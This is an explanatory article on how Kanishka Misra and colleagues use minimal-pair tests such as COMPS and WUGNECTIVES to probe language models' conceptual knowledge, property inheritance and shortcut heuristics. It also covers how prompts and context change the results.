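# Kanishka Misra on what minimal-pair tests show about understanding in language models

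## What is a minimal-pair test, and why does Misra use it?

Kanishka Misra is a linguist who studies what language models know about everyday concepts, for example that robins fly, that horses have hooves, and that what is true of birds in general is probably true of sparrows. A language model (LM) is a neural network that learns to predict words from their context, so any concepts an LM has come from its training text. Misra earned his doctorate at Purdue University with a dissertation, *On Semantic Cognition, Inductive Generalization, and Language Models*, on how far LMs capture human conceptual knowledge and reasoning. After a postdoctoral fellowship at the University of Texas at Austin, he became a research assistant professor at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago (TTIC), and in 2025 he returned to UT Austin as an assistant professor of linguistics. Most of his papers, and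 the claims in them, are joint work with colleagues.

Misra's main tool is the minimal pair, a pair of test items that differ only in the feature under study, with one correct and the other incorrect. The experimenter checks whether the model gives the correct item a higher probability, rather than asking it which is right. This is behavioural evidence, which comes from a model's outputs or output probabilities rather than its internal workings.

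### From grammar to concepts

Researchers first used minimal pairs on LMs to test grammar. For example, "These patients do respect themselves" is grammatical, but "These patients do respect himself" is not. An LM that has learned number agreement should give the first sentence a higher probability. Comparing the two sentences helps isolate grammar because a sentence's probability also depends on other factors, especially its length and how rare its words are, and most of these are shared by sentences that differ in only one word. Katz (2026), in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, credits Rebecca Marvin and Tal Linzen with introducing the approach to systematic LM evaluation in 2018. Two years later, Alex Warstadt and colleagues scaled it up in BLiMP, a benchmark with 1,000 pairs for each of 67 grammatical patterns.

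Misra's early paper *minicons* (2022) moves from testing grammar to testing meaning. Misra first ran BLiMP on 145 snapshots of BERT, a widely used LM, at different stages of training. Agreement in number and gender reached its final level within about 20,000 of 2 million training steps, while the rules about which phrases a question word can move out of took longest to learn. He then used the same kind of comparison to test plausibility. In one story, Tim enters a baking contest, makes either an extremely greasy donut or a great cheesecake, and wins. Misra scored the sentence about Tim winning after each version of the story and took the version that made it more probable as the model's choice. The best of 23 LMs chose correctly 61% of the time, compared with 51% for chance and 93% for people.

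*COMPS* (Misra, Rayz and Ettinger, 2022), short for "conceptual minimal pair sentences", applies the method to concepts. A typical pair is "A robin can fly" and "A penguin can fly". Both are grammatical, but only the first is true. The facts come from a database for which 123 people listed properties of everyday things. They listed "can breathe" for only 6 of 152 animals, presumably because it is too obvious to mention. If omissions counted as "no", a model would be marked wrong for saying that a walrus can breathe. Misra and his co-authors therefore used a version that he and others had extended by hand, with 521 concepts and 3,645 properties.

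### Scoring a pair

A left-to-right LM gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a string. Because this product gets very small, researchers use its logarithm, called the log-probability. It is a negative number, and the closer it is to zero, the more probable the string.

The COMPS rule is to hold the property phrase constant and change the concept in front of it. For the robin and the penguin, one compares

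log p(can fly | A robin) with log p(can fly | A penguin)

where the bar means "given that the text so far is". If the first number is higher, the model gets the item right.

For example, GPT-J scored the phrase "has hooves" at −3.829 after "A horse" and −4.963 after "A dog". The score for the horse is higher by 1.134, so the item counts as correct. GPT-J, with six billion parameters, was the largest model given the full test, though it is small by present standards. The same rule applies when the sentence uses a nonce word, an invented word such as "wug" that keeps a model from relying on stored facts about the word. When the input stated that a fep is a horse, GPT-J scored "has hooves" for the fep at −2.153; when it stated that a fep is a dog, the score was −3.392.

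Why not just compare the two whole sentences? Because the probability of a whole sentence splits into two parts:

log p(A robin can fly) = log p(A robin) + log p(can fly | A robin)

The first part reflects how often people write about robins, which has nothing to do with flight. A rare noun would lower its sentence's score even if the sentence was true. Scoring the property given the concept drops that part, and Misra and colleagues cite earlier work in which this way of scoring gave stable comparisons across items. The scored phrase is also the same in both sentences of the pair, so it has the same number of tokens, and adding up the token scores gives the same verdict as averaging them. That choice can change the verdict when whole sentences of different lengths are scored, which is why Misra divided by length in his BLiMP experiment. Models such as BERT use the words on both sides of a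 gap, so for these the team had to use a substitute score, hiding the words one at a time and measuring how well the model recovered them.

Accuracy is the percentage of pairs in which the correct concept gets the higher score. Chance is 50%, because each pair has two options. A score well below 50% means that something pulls the model towards the wrong answer. COMPS pairs each correct concept with four different incorrect ones, and it also reports a stricter figure that gives the model credit only if the correct concept scores higher in all four pairs. Random guessing would achieve this 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25% of the time.

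Some of Misra's later experiments put a question to the model, and these need a different score. Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, asked things like "Given that dogs are daxable, is it true that corgis are daxable?" Padmanabhan, Song and Misra (2026), in *Bears, all bears, and some bears*, asked models that take images as well as text whether a new property extends to a particular animal. The score is the share of "Yes" in the probability that goes to either answer:

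p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No))

Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.30, "No" 0.10, and other ways of starting a reply the remaining 0.60. The score is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10), or 0.75, which leaves out the other 0.60. The model spreads its probability for each answer over four spellings, with a capital or small first letter and with or without a space in front. Padmanabhan and colleagues add up the probabilities of the four spellings before dividing. Rodriguez and colleagues had taken the more probable of two spellings, and counted any score above 0.5 as a "Yes".

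The two scores are vulnerable to different biases. In COMPS, a model's general preference for the phrase "can fly" cancels out because both sentences contain it. But a model with a general preference for the word "Yes" would score above 0.5 on every question, so Rodriguez and colleagues made "No" the right answer for half of their category pairs. The model must also treat the text as a question to answer. They used only models that had gone through instruction tuning (further training in following instructions), because the untuned versions had done worse in their first trials.

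Misra wrote the software for these experiments himself. It is called minicons, an open-source Python library built on transformers, the standard package for running openly available LMs. One of its two modules returns probabilities for single tokens, whole sentences, or one part of a sentence given the rest, using the same commands for left-to-right models and models like BERT. The other extracts the vectors of numbers that represent a word or phrase inside a model. The COMPS experiments and the two question-based studies both used minicons.

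### The case against probing and filling in blanks

When Misra and his co-authors built COMPS, researchers had two established ways of testing LMs' knowledge of properties. One was the probing classifier, a small separate program trained to predict from an LM's internal vectors whether a property applies to a concept. The other was the fill-in-the-blank test, in which the LM supplies a missing word.

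They object to probing mainly because it cannot separate properties that always occur together. Everything in the database that is an animal can also breathe and grow, so a probe for "is an animal" and a probe for "can breathe" would learn from the same yes/no labels. They would return exactly the same result, even if the LM knew one property well and the other hardly at all. A sentence test puts the property into words, so "can breathe" and "can grow" are different test items and can produce different results. This is a good argument, but the results can still be ambiguous. A model might pass both items knowing only that bears are animals and bottles are not, and different results on the two could come from the wording as well as from knowledge.

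Another problem with fill-in-the-blank tests is that they call for a single word, which rules out any property that takes several words to express. A blank can also have many correct answers. If the experimenter expects "fly" for "Ravens can ___" and the model gives something else that ravens do, the model loses the point despite being right. A minimal pair instead gives the model a choice between one correct and one incorrect option, and the experimenter can make that choice harder or easier by picking an incorrect concept closer to the correct one or further from it.

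Misra and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs many pairs to test one property. COMPS has 49,280 pairs in its basic set, about 14 per property. Using so many would have been expensive with GPT-3, which they could reach only through a paid service, so they tested it on 1,200 pairs from each part of COMPS. *XCOMPS*, a 17-language successor by He, Nie and colleagues, used direct questions, probability comparisons and probes side by side. Misra later studied the models' internals as well, for reasons related to the limits of behavioural evidence.

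### What the comparison measures

A minimal-pair test measures relative preference. GPT-J's scores of −3.829 for horses and −4.963 for dogs show only that the model gave "has hooves" a higher probability after one noun than after the other. A model could produce that ranking while giving "has hooves" a fairly high probability after both nouns, or a low one after both, so the scores don't justify saying that GPT-J believes horses have hooves or dogs lack them.

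Accuracy also discards the size of the gap between the two scores. In two harder versions of the hooves item, which add a sentence about a second, irrelevant creature, GPT-J scored the dog higher, by 0.024 in one version and 0.524 in the other. The first is close to a tie, but accuracy counts each as one error. Katz suggests that the gap might measure a model's confidence, but says that how far this holds is an open question. The Yes/No score can keep more of this information if researchers don't reduce it to a yes or no at a threshold of 0.5.

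There is also a more basic worry, about whether probability can tell us anything about correctness at all. Critics had objected that if it could, some threshold should divide the grammatical sentences from the ungrammatical ones, and none does. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, answer with a theory. A string's probability, they say, depends on how likely anyone is to want to express its message, and on whether the speaker expresses it grammatically. Call the probability of the message P(m), and let ε be the small chance of a grammatical slip. Then, roughly,

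log p(grammatical string) ≈ log P(m)

log p(ungrammatical string) ≈ log P(m) + log ε + a constant

If both strings carry the same message, subtracting one line from the other removes P(m) and leaves only the error's effect on probability. If the messages differ, P(m) remains and can outweigh that effect. GPT-2, an older LM, assigns a higher probability to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" than to the correct "The moons emerge", probably because people mostly talk about one moon.

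The theory makes three predictions, which Hu and colleagues tested on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. First, the probabilities of the two sentences in a pair should rise and fall together. They do, though less so as the match in meaning gets looser. Second, the difference in probability should follow the difference in how acceptable people find the two sentences. This held in both languages, although the expected weakening for looser pairs appeared only in English. Third, probability should separate good sentences from bad poorly when all the sentences are pooled. On a scale where 0.5 is no separation and 1 is perfect, no version of the probability score got above 0.75, while the same models chose correctly in about 80% of pairs. The lack of a probability threshold between good and bad sentences is therefore expected and doesn't count against the models. Wang, Qiu and colleagues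 describe the same difference between tightly controlled pairs and sentences in general in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*.

Misra welcomed the paper on Bluesky in November 2025. "Nice to see the practice of using minimal pairs being formalized!" he wrote, quoting Jennifer Hu's announcement of the paper from the day before. Two of its five authors, Siyuan Song and Kyle Mahowald, work in his department. His one-line comment is about a theory of grammar tests, and it doesn't show that he thinks the theory covers his own tests of concepts.

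Hu and colleagues' theory does not directly cover conceptual minimal pairs. They define a minimal pair as a grammatical string and a faulty one that is probably a botched attempt at the same message. "A robin can fly" and "A penguin can fly" are both grammatical, and they carry different messages. Neither contains an error whose effect on probability could be isolated, and the pair compares the very message probabilities that the theory is designed to cancel. Scoring the property given the concept removes the effect of how often people mention penguins, but not the effect of what they tend to say about penguins when they do. What people say is an imperfect guide to what is true of penguins, since the volunteers left breathing off the list for 146 of 152 animals.

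## How do Misra's tests tell knowledge from a shortcut?

A model can give "has hooves" a higher probability after "a horse" than after "a dog" even if it has learned little about horses. The phrase "a horse has hooves" may have appeared many times in its training data, or the model may have learned only that the words "horse" and "hooves" tend to occur near each other. If the pair were a horse and a chair, a loose association between hooves and animals would be enough. Researchers call these shortcuts heuristics, and each can produce the right answer in a simple minimal-pair test. Misra and his co-authors designed COMPS to rule them out one at a time.

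### Adding one control at a time

Misra and colleagues ran the 49,280 base pairs on 22 LMs with between 11 million and 6 billion parameters. To see whether a model had only coarse distinctions to go on, they varied how close the wrong concept was to the right one. For "has striped patterns", where the right concept is the zebra, the wrong ones are:

- the horse, its nearest neighbour in a hierarchy of categories
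- the deer, which shares the most listed properties with it
- the giraffe, whose name appears in similar contexts
- the bat, a random pick

A model that can tell animals from objects can correctly identify that a bear can breathe and a bottle can't, but that distinction doesn't help it decide whether a walrus or a shark is the mammal, since both are animals.

Models did much worse when the wrong concept was similar to the right one. The weakest model scored 71% when the wrong concept was random, while the best score against similar concepts was 76%, by GPT-J. On the stricter measure, which requires the right answer against all four wrong concepts, GPT-J led with 53%, far above the 6.25% expected from guessing, but it still made at least one error on almost half of the facts. The top score on this measure was 71% for category membership ("is a mammal") and only 43% for sounds, textures and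 other non-visual perceptual properties. When each pair was counted separately, average accuracy across all models was 68.4%. A newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, had the same difficulty when He and colleagues tested it on XCOMPS. It easily chose a toaster over a wren as the thing used for heating food, but did worse when the alternative was a coffee maker.

The next set of sentences deals with memorised phrases. It covers the 152 animals in the data and introduces an invented one:

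"A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug can fly."

"A wug is a penguin. Therefore, a wug can fly."

This tests property inheritance, which means inferring that a thing has a property because its category has it. Having read "robins can fly" is no longer enough, because the sentence to score is about a wug. The models averaged 68.9%, against 67.1% on the base pairs about the same animals, so Misra and colleagues conclude that memorised phrases did not explain the models' performance on the base set.

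A model could still pass by word association, though, because one version contains "robin" and the other "penguin", and "fly" is more likely in a text that mentions robins. The last set therefore adds a distractor, a meaningful but irrelevant sentence, so that both versions of an item open with "A wug is a robin. A dax is a penguin." One version then concludes that the wug can fly, and the other that the dax can.

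The two versions differ only in the name just before the scored phrase, so any effect "robin" has on the probability of "can fly" is the same in both. To choose correctly, the model has to keep track of which creature is the robin. Average accuracy fell to 59.2% when the distractor came before the relevant sentence and to 47.2% when it came between that sentence and the conclusion. The 47.2% is statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

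### Why the two orders belong together

A model that always favours the most recently mentioned creature will attribute flight to the wug when given "A dax is a penguin. A wug is a robin", and will be right every time. If the two sentences are swapped, it will attribute flight to the dax and be wrong every time. The table compares this rule with some other ways of answering, in percent correct.

| Way of answering | Distractor before | Distractor in between | Average |
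|---|---|---|---|
| Always the latest creature | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Always the first creature | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Word association alone | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Inheritance, with all the facts known | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The 22 LMs | 59.2 | 47.2 | 53.2 |

A model that follows the latest-creature rule would get a perfect score if tested only in the "before" order. Averaging its scores across both orders would bring it down to chance, but would make it indistinguishable from a model that guesses at random. The two scores therefore have to be reported separately. Misra, Ettinger and Mahowald (2024), in *Experimental Contexts Can Facilitate Robust Semantic Property Inference in Language Models*, describe the COMPS failure as a recency bias, so they count a model as robust only if it succeeds in both orders.

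The average of the 22 models also hides a difference between two kinds of model. Models like BERT did worse with a distractor, but its position had no consistent effect. The left-to-right models did much worse when the distractor was close to the conclusion, and this effect grew with model size. With the distractor in that position, GPT-J, the largest, got about 24% correct, which is 26.2 points below chance. That figure covers only items whose base pair GPT-J had got right, so missing facts can't explain it.

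GPT-J chose the wrong creature three times out of four, which is the best evidence in COMPS that a model used a shortcut. A model that was guessing would score about 50%, so this error rate requires a consistent bias towards the wrong creature. GPT-J may still have had some ability to draw the right inference, because a recency bias could have outweighed it. COMPS also doesn't include human responses, so we can't tell from it whether people ever make the same mistake.

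Larger models still had the problem at the time. On a smaller sample, all four of the original GPT-3 models, up to 175 billion parameters, scored below chance with the distractor in between. The largest of them and three further-trained versions of it all got about 91% of the nonce-word items right when there was no distractor. One of those versions, text-davinci-002, scored below chance in both orders. Position alone can't explain that, because a model following a position rule would gain as much in one order as it lost in the other. All these models were tested without examples or instructions, a choice critics have since questioned.

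A recent experiment gives some outside support for the design of COMPS. BabyLM is a yearly challenge to train small LMs on roughly the amount of language a child hears. For the 2026 edition, Bylinina (*Augustinian BabyLM*, 2026) gave some words starting vectors computed from pictures of the things they name, then trained the models on text as usual. Compared with models that started from random vectors, these gained 1.37 points on the COMPS base set and 3.65 on the nonce-word set, with gains in all nine configurations. They gained almost nothing on the distractor sets. The picture-based vectors plausibly add knowledge of what things look like, and they improved the scores that depend on such knowledge but not those where, in Bylinina's words, "surface cues dominate". The gains are small, and most configurations had a single training run.

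The same study shows that a test has to balance other biases besides order. In a separate test of colour, size, shape and material, one run of the picture-based model seemed to gain about 5 points when the correct noun had a picture-based vector, and to lose about 5 when the incorrect noun had one. The model preferred sentences with those nouns whether or not they were true. Each pair of nouns had a mirror item in which the other noun was correct, and when Bylinina scored the two items together, the preference cancelled out.

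### Successes after a failure

Misra and colleagues also looked at the base pairs that models failed. If a model doesn't favour the robin over the penguin for "can fly", it seems to lack the fact that a wug would have to inherit. Yet models that failed a base pair still passed the matching nonce-word item 41.3% of the time. They passed the distractor items 55.6% of the time with the distractor before and 42.8% with it in between. The team calls these successes spurious and takes their number as further evidence that the models probably rely on heuristics.

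The percentages are limited evidence, because they fit random guessing at least as well as they fit any particular shortcut. A model that guessed at random would pass half of the items after a failure, and two of the three figures are below half.

Comparing them with what happened after a base success is more informative. The published averages allow a rough estimate. Models got 67.1% of the animal base pairs right and 32.9% wrong, so if x is their accuracy on nonce-word items after a base success,

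0.671 × x + 0.329 × 41.3% = 68.9%

which makes x about 82%. Without a distractor, then, models passed about 82% of the time when they had the base fact and 41% when they didn't. That is a large difference in the right direction, though word association could produce it too, since a weak link between "robin" and "fly" would hurt on both items. With a distractor the difference nearly disappears. The same sum gives about 61% against 55.6% for one order and 49% against 42.8% for the other. Having the base fact hardly helped once a second creature was in the text, and that is more damaging to the models than the spurious successes are.

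The team also repeated its main comparison using only items with a correct base pair. The distractors hurt performance just as much on those items, so the overall conclusion doesn't depend on how one interprets the spurious cases.

### Checks on the wording

A nonce word is useful only if it is new to the model. "Wug" comes from a famous experiment on child language, it has been on Wikipedia for years, and pictures of wugs usually look like birds. A model might be more likely to accept that a wug flies than that it has hooves. To check, Misra and colleagues replaced their four nonce words with strings of random consonants and vowels, such as "kifosa" and "lepuvu". The models made the same choice as before on 80% of items. The team also tried changing "A wug is a robin" to "A wug is a type of robin", and the choices matched 90% of the time.

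Those averages are mostly reassuring, but agreement was lower on items with a distractor, which matter most for the conclusions. With new nonce words, it was 93% without a distractor and 73 to 74% with one, compared with the 50% expected from random choices. Two mid-sized models, GPT-Neo 1.3B and 2.7B, rose to around chance on the in-between items once the words changed, while GPT-J stayed well below chance. The overall pattern is therefore fairly secure, but a model's choice on any single distractor item is not reliable.

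Work by a group unconnected with Misra supports the same conclusion. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) compared sentences about unlikely events with sentences about impossible ones. One typical pair is "the car was given a parking ticket by the explorer" and the same sentence ending in "brake". An explorer could hand out a ticket and a brake could not, but "brake" fits the topic of cars. Word association therefore favors the impossible sentence, whereas in COMPS it doesn't help with either answer. Every model in the comparison, including Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, scored at or below chance in both English and Mandarin. In a family of models with up to 12 billion parameters, neither size nor further training raised the score above chance. The sets are small, with 154 English and 57 Mandarin pairs, and cover only one kind of impossibility, in which a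 lifeless thing does something only a living thing can do. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also found that in models with at least 2 billion parameters, the internal vectors separate these impossible events from unlikely ones more reliably than the output probabilities do. A bad score on these pairs may therefore reflect the probabilities more than what the model has stored.

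### What a connective says about a wug

Misra's later work with nonce words moves from "is a" sentences to connectives, words such as "because" and "although" that link two statements. Earlier studies mostly gave a model two statements and tested whether it could supply the right connective, which it could often do from knowledge of the world. *WUGNECTIVES* (Brubaker, Sheffield and colleagues, 2025), which Misra co-wrote, reverses the task. It gives models a sentence like "Because I love leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes" and tests whether they can work out that wugs are leafy vegetables. Since "wug" is a made-up word, a model has no stored facts about wugs and has to get the answer from the sentence.

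The team wrote 740 such sentences with 41 connectives and put each into 12 differently worded prompts, for 8,880 items. They tested 17 LMs with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Chance accuracy is again 50%.

Thirteen of the 17 models scored at least 5 points above chance on connectives that express a cause, but all 17 were at chance on concessive connectives, which signal that something holds despite an expectation. For example, "Although I hate leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes" implies that wugs are leafy vegetables, because otherwise the preference would not go against an expectation. Models often did worse than chance when "although" or "even though" opened the sentence. A connective's frequency in a large sample of web text did not predict how well models handled it.

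The causal and concessive results also need to be read together. Suppose a model outputs that wugs are leafy vegetables if the speaker loves leafy vegetables, and that they aren't if the speaker hates them, whatever the connective. On simple sentences of this form, it would get every "because" item right and every "although" item wrong. A good score on causal connectives is therefore weak evidence that a model has used the word "because". This rule alone doesn't explain the concessive results, since it predicts 0% and the models scored near 50%, but partial reliance on it would fit both sets of scores.

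Brubaker and colleagues found another possible shortcut in their own items about time. After "Wugfest happened before Daxday took place", the question is which event started first. Always choosing the event mentioned first would score 92.5% on connectives like "before", "then" and "afterwards". Of the 12 connectives in that group, only "before" and "even before" can open a sentence, so with the rest the earlier event is nearly always mentioned first. On connectives like "after" and "once", which move more freely, the same rule would score 56.4%. COMPS could remove a position rule by swapping two sentences, but English doesn't allow that swap with "then". The team says they can't tell from accuracy whether the models used the rule, and that finding out would take a causal analysis of the models' inner workings.

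Reasoning-based tuning made a clear difference to the scores, but model size and instruction tuning did not. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, further trained on worked-out reasoning from the larger DeepSeek R1, beat the two other versions of the same model by an estimated 6 to 8 points overall. It did better on everything except concessive connectives, and reached 82% on items like "I like wugs, for example, daxes are nice", which implies that daxes are wugs. The comparison isn't quite fair, because this model wrote out its reasoning before answering while the others had to answer at once. It is also a single model, and a small one by today's standards. The paper's conclusions are limited to the models tested.

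They then replaced the nonce words with real ones, as in "Because I love fruits, I prefer mangos to kale". Accuracy went up, and larger models now did better than smaller ones. Accuracy improved least on concessive connectives. A model can answer whether mangos are fruits without reading the sentence about them, and larger models have learned more such facts. If the experiment had used only real words, understanding of connectives would have appeared to improve with model size.

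## Does failing a test show that a model lacks the knowledge?

People in psychology experiments usually get instructions and a few practice items. In COMPS, Misra and his co-authors tested models zero-shot, with no instructions or worked examples. The prompt was just something like "A wug is a robin. A dax is a penguin. Therefore, a wug". A model that favours the wrong creature may be unable to draw the inference, or the prompt may have given it too little information about what kind of text it was continuing.

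Andrew Lampinen, a researcher at DeepMind, raised this objection in 2022. Language models learn to imitate text by many people with different beliefs, cultures and habits, so after a very short prompt a model may give too little probability to the kind of continuation the experimenter has in mind. Lampinen wanted researchers to use instructions and examples to guide models into "an experiment-appropriate behavioral context", as psychologists do with people. The objection is weaker for minimal pairs than for open questions, because the model only has to rank the pair correctly, even if both probabilities are tiny. However, context can also change how the model ranks the pair.

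In the COMPS paper, Misra and colleagues call the criticism "valid" and accept that examples might help models cope with distractors, though they add that such gains had mostly appeared in models much larger than theirs. They also warn that examples could teach a heuristic. If the first creature has the property in every example, a model can get the next item right by choosing the first creature again, without using any knowledge of robins or penguins. Zero-shot prompts avoid this problem, but a fair test with examples would need extra controls, which Misra and colleagues left for later work.

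### Examples that fit two rules

Misra, Allyson Ettinger and Kyle Mahowald built those controls in 2024. They took the COMPS items with two invented creatures and put between zero and six in-context examples, meaning solved items, in front of each test item. In one condition the first creature inherited the property in every example:

"A wug is a beaver. A dax is a gorilla. Therefore, a wug has a flat tail."

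In the other condition, the correct answer was always the most recent creature. Either way, a model could match the examples equally well by working out which creature is the beaver or by picking the creature in the usual position.

Test items that break the position rule show whether a model relies on position or infers the property from the animal, much as swapping the sentences did in COMPS. After six examples in which the first creature was correct, a model that relies on position will do worse when the second one is correct, while a model that makes the inference will do equally well either way. The gap between the two scores measures how much a model relies on position. The team also measured each model's "base" knowledge, using the real animals' names and no examples, to show how high the scores could be expected to go.

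They tested 12 models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. Eight were trained only to predict text, among them GPT-2 XL, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and the other four were instruction-tuned versions of some of those eight. The test set had 256 pairs, and the team used ten different sets of examples so that the result wouldn't depend on one lucky choice. The test reused no animal, property or nonce word from the examples. The correct answer alternated between the two test names, "gek" and "wif", so a model that always chose the same one would score 50%. The team also tried four instructions. In one of them, aliens have arrived with their own words for Earth's animals, and the model has to help them learn about the animals.

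Without examples, the eight untuned models were at chance on average, as in COMPS, and instructions alone didn't change that. They improved steadily with examples, until they did about as well on the invented creatures as on the real animals. Llama 2 13B and OLMo 7B sometimes relied on position when given no instructions, but overall the models also improved on items that broke the position rule. This is good evidence that failing COMPS zero-shot did not mean a model was unable to make the inference. The examples can't have taught the models to prefer inheritance over position, since the examples fit both rules.

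### The same content as a question

Misra and colleagues then recast the same content as a question. They followed the two opening sentences with "Question: Which one of them has a flat tail? Answer:" and compared the probabilities the model gave to the two names. Because this format scores the names themselves, rather than a property given a name as in the original, and the position rule is about names, the team expected position to have a stronger effect.

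Position affected the results in "about 11 out of 16" cases, with eight untuned models each tested with and without instructions. In nine of those cases, relying on position drastically hurt performance. The gap was widest for GPT-2 XL, OPT 6.7B, Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B, some of which fell below chance on items that broke the rule. Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B also relied somewhat on position but stayed above chance throughout, close to their base knowledge.

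A model that succeeds in one format and fails in the other can't simply lack the knowledge, since both formats need the same facts about beavers and gorillas. It is also not unreasonable for a model to follow position after six examples in which position always gave the right answer. The model followed one of two rules that fit the examples, and this counts as a failure only because the experimenters intended the other rule, inheritance. The result still counts against the idea that these models draw the inference reliably, because a small change in wording made many of them stop drawing it.

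Instruction tuning helped. All four tuned models scored above chance in both formats when given instructions. Gemma's tuned version did about equally well with no examples and with six, so an instruction alone seems to have been enough context for that model.

OLMo-7B-Instruct was less robust than its average suggested. On the question format, it favoured whichever creature came first, even after six examples in which the most recent one was right. Averaging over the two kinds of examples hides this kind of bias. Suppose a model scores 80% when the first creature is correct and 60% when the second is. After "first" examples, it scores 80% on items that keep the rule and 60% on items that break it. After "most recent" examples, those figures are reversed. Both types of item therefore average 70%, and the gap meant to reveal reliance on position disappears. The team saw the bias only when they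 looked at the two conditions separately.

They concluded that examples and instructions can produce real property inheritance, but that "mastery of this ability has yet to be robustly achieved". They acknowledged that the study used a single dataset, covered only English, and didn't examine the computations inside the models. They also reported each model's results with the instruction that gave it the best average score, which makes those results somewhat optimistic.

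### How earlier text changes a judgement

Context can also make a model look much worse than it is. Sinha, Gauthier and colleagues, including Misra, studied this with grammatical minimal pairs in *Language model acceptability judgements are not always robust to context* (2022). Most such tests present a sentence on its own, although LMs learn from long stretches of text. They added up to 1,000 tokens of other sentences before both members of a pair and checked whether the model still preferred the grammatical one. They tested GPT-2 and five OPT models with up to 6.7 billion parameters.

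The effect depended on what the added sentences were:

| Text before the pair | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia sentences | No significant effect |
| Grammatical sentences testing the same rule | Up to 20 points higher |
| Ungrammatical sentences breaking a different rule | Up to 20 points lower |
| Ungrammatical sentences breaking the same rule | More than 70 points lower for OPT 6.7B |

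The drop was larger for longer contexts and for larger models. Accuracy fell far below chance, which means the models mostly preferred the ungrammatical sentence. A model with no grasp of the rule couldn't do that, because it couldn't tell which sentence was ungrammatical. A better explanation for the low score is that the models can tell the two sentences apart and are following the pattern of the ungrammatical sentences that came before them.

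That reasoning doesn't apply to every score below chance. GPT-J fell below chance on COMPS distractor items because of a recency bias, which requires no knowledge of animals. Sinha and colleagues therefore looked for a simpler explanation of their own results by checking whether accuracy with grammatical contexts rose when the context shared more words or more grammatical relations with the test sentence. The correlations were only 0.18 and 0.11, too weak to account for most of the effect. The researchers suggest that the models respond to something more abstract, such as whether the preceding sentences are acceptable, and warn that short, isolated test sentences may misrepresent what models can do.

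### Having knowledge and deploying it

These studies suggest that a model may have knowledge that it doesn't use in a particular test. In *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025), with Misra as one of two senior authors, tried to measure whether models have knowledge separately from whether they use it. Taxonomic knowledge is knowing which categories belong to which, for example that dogs are canines and canines are mammals. The team compared seven LMs with versions trained further on images and text. Each pair works like a minimal pair of models, because both models share the same starting point.

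To test deployment, the team turned 1,342 images into written descriptions and gave models only the text, with yes/no questions about each scene. If the description mentioned a dog, the question might be whether there were any mammals in the scene. The answer depends on knowing that dogs are mammals, but the question doesn't ask about that directly. Each question came with four others about things that weren't there, such as fruit, and a model got credit only if it answered all five correctly. Random guessing would do this about 3% of the time. The full set has 148,020 questions.

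Six of the seven image-trained models still beat their text-only counterparts. Some of them had seen the original questions in training, so the team also tried the questions without the descriptions. Most models then scored between 49% and 60%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 89% to 99% with the descriptions. Memorised answers therefore can't explain the advantage.

The next test had 1,380 direct questions about the categories, such as "Is it true that a cat is an animal?" This time, the two models in most pairs did about equally well, and both scored high. The models' internal vectors for words were also organised in nearly the same way. For every pair, the similarities between words in one model correlated with those in the other at 0.95 or more. It seems that the text-only models had much the same taxonomic knowledge as the image-trained ones but were worse at applying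 it to a scene.

Qin and colleagues looked for that difference in the pair with the clearest gap in scores, two versions of Qwen 2.5. They measured how similar each model's vector for "dog" in the description was to its vector for "mammal" in the question. This similarity was usually a better predictor of correct answers in the image-trained version. That version's vectors also made it easier to distinguish questions with a true category from questions with a false one. These results are correlations from a single pair of models, and the researchers say they don't establish a cause. The equal scores on direct questions could also hide a small difference in knowledge, since both models do well on them.

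The distinction is useful, but it could excuse any failure, because one can always say the model had the knowledge and didn't use it. Researchers therefore need separate evidence of the knowledge, such as results from the direct questions here, the base pairs in COMPS, or a precondition test, which checks beforehand for abilities that the main experiment depends on. If a model also fails the direct test in several formats and with examples, missing knowledge is the more likely explanation.

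### What carries over to current models

Most of these results come from models that are now old or small. The largest model in the 2024 study had 13 billion parameters, and the largest in Qin's had 11 billion. When Misra, Ettinger and Mahowald wrote that models had yet to master property inheritance, they were describing models of that generation.

Researchers who use log-probabilities still often work with small open models, partly because they can read every probability and follow a model through its training. *COMPS* is still used, for example as a comparison in *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026), a study of how models such as Pythia 12B develop. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) studied property induction, which is closely related to inheritance. For example, someone who learns that robins have some property extends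 it to sparrows more readily than to whales. They taught open models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters about eight invented things, which could be sorted into categories only by the properties they shared. When a model learned a new property of one thing, it assigned that property a higher probability for the thing's closest relative than for members of other categories.

Larger models showed this effect less than smaller ones trained on the same new facts. Sobotka and colleagues suspect that larger models memorise each fact so quickly that they need the categories less, and they confirmed the faster memorisation in one of the two model families. A larger model therefore won't necessarily apply what it has learned about one thing to another. But the result holds for a fixed amount of new data, and it doesn't predict how a frontier model trained on vastly more text will behave.

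*Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of grammar, provides some evidence from a newer model. GPT-5.4 read 40 invented verbs in context and correctly sorted all of them into verbs of transfer, like "give", and verbs of moving along with something. Assigning a new word to a category is the first step in property inheritance. A COMPS distractor item also requires the model to know what the category implies and to avoid confusing two creatures, but the best current models probably wouldn't find that hard. Newer tests require more. *DERELAB* (2026), for example, uses nonce words in hierarchies with exceptions. A later statement can block a property that a thing would otherwise inherit, and another can restore it for a more specific kind.

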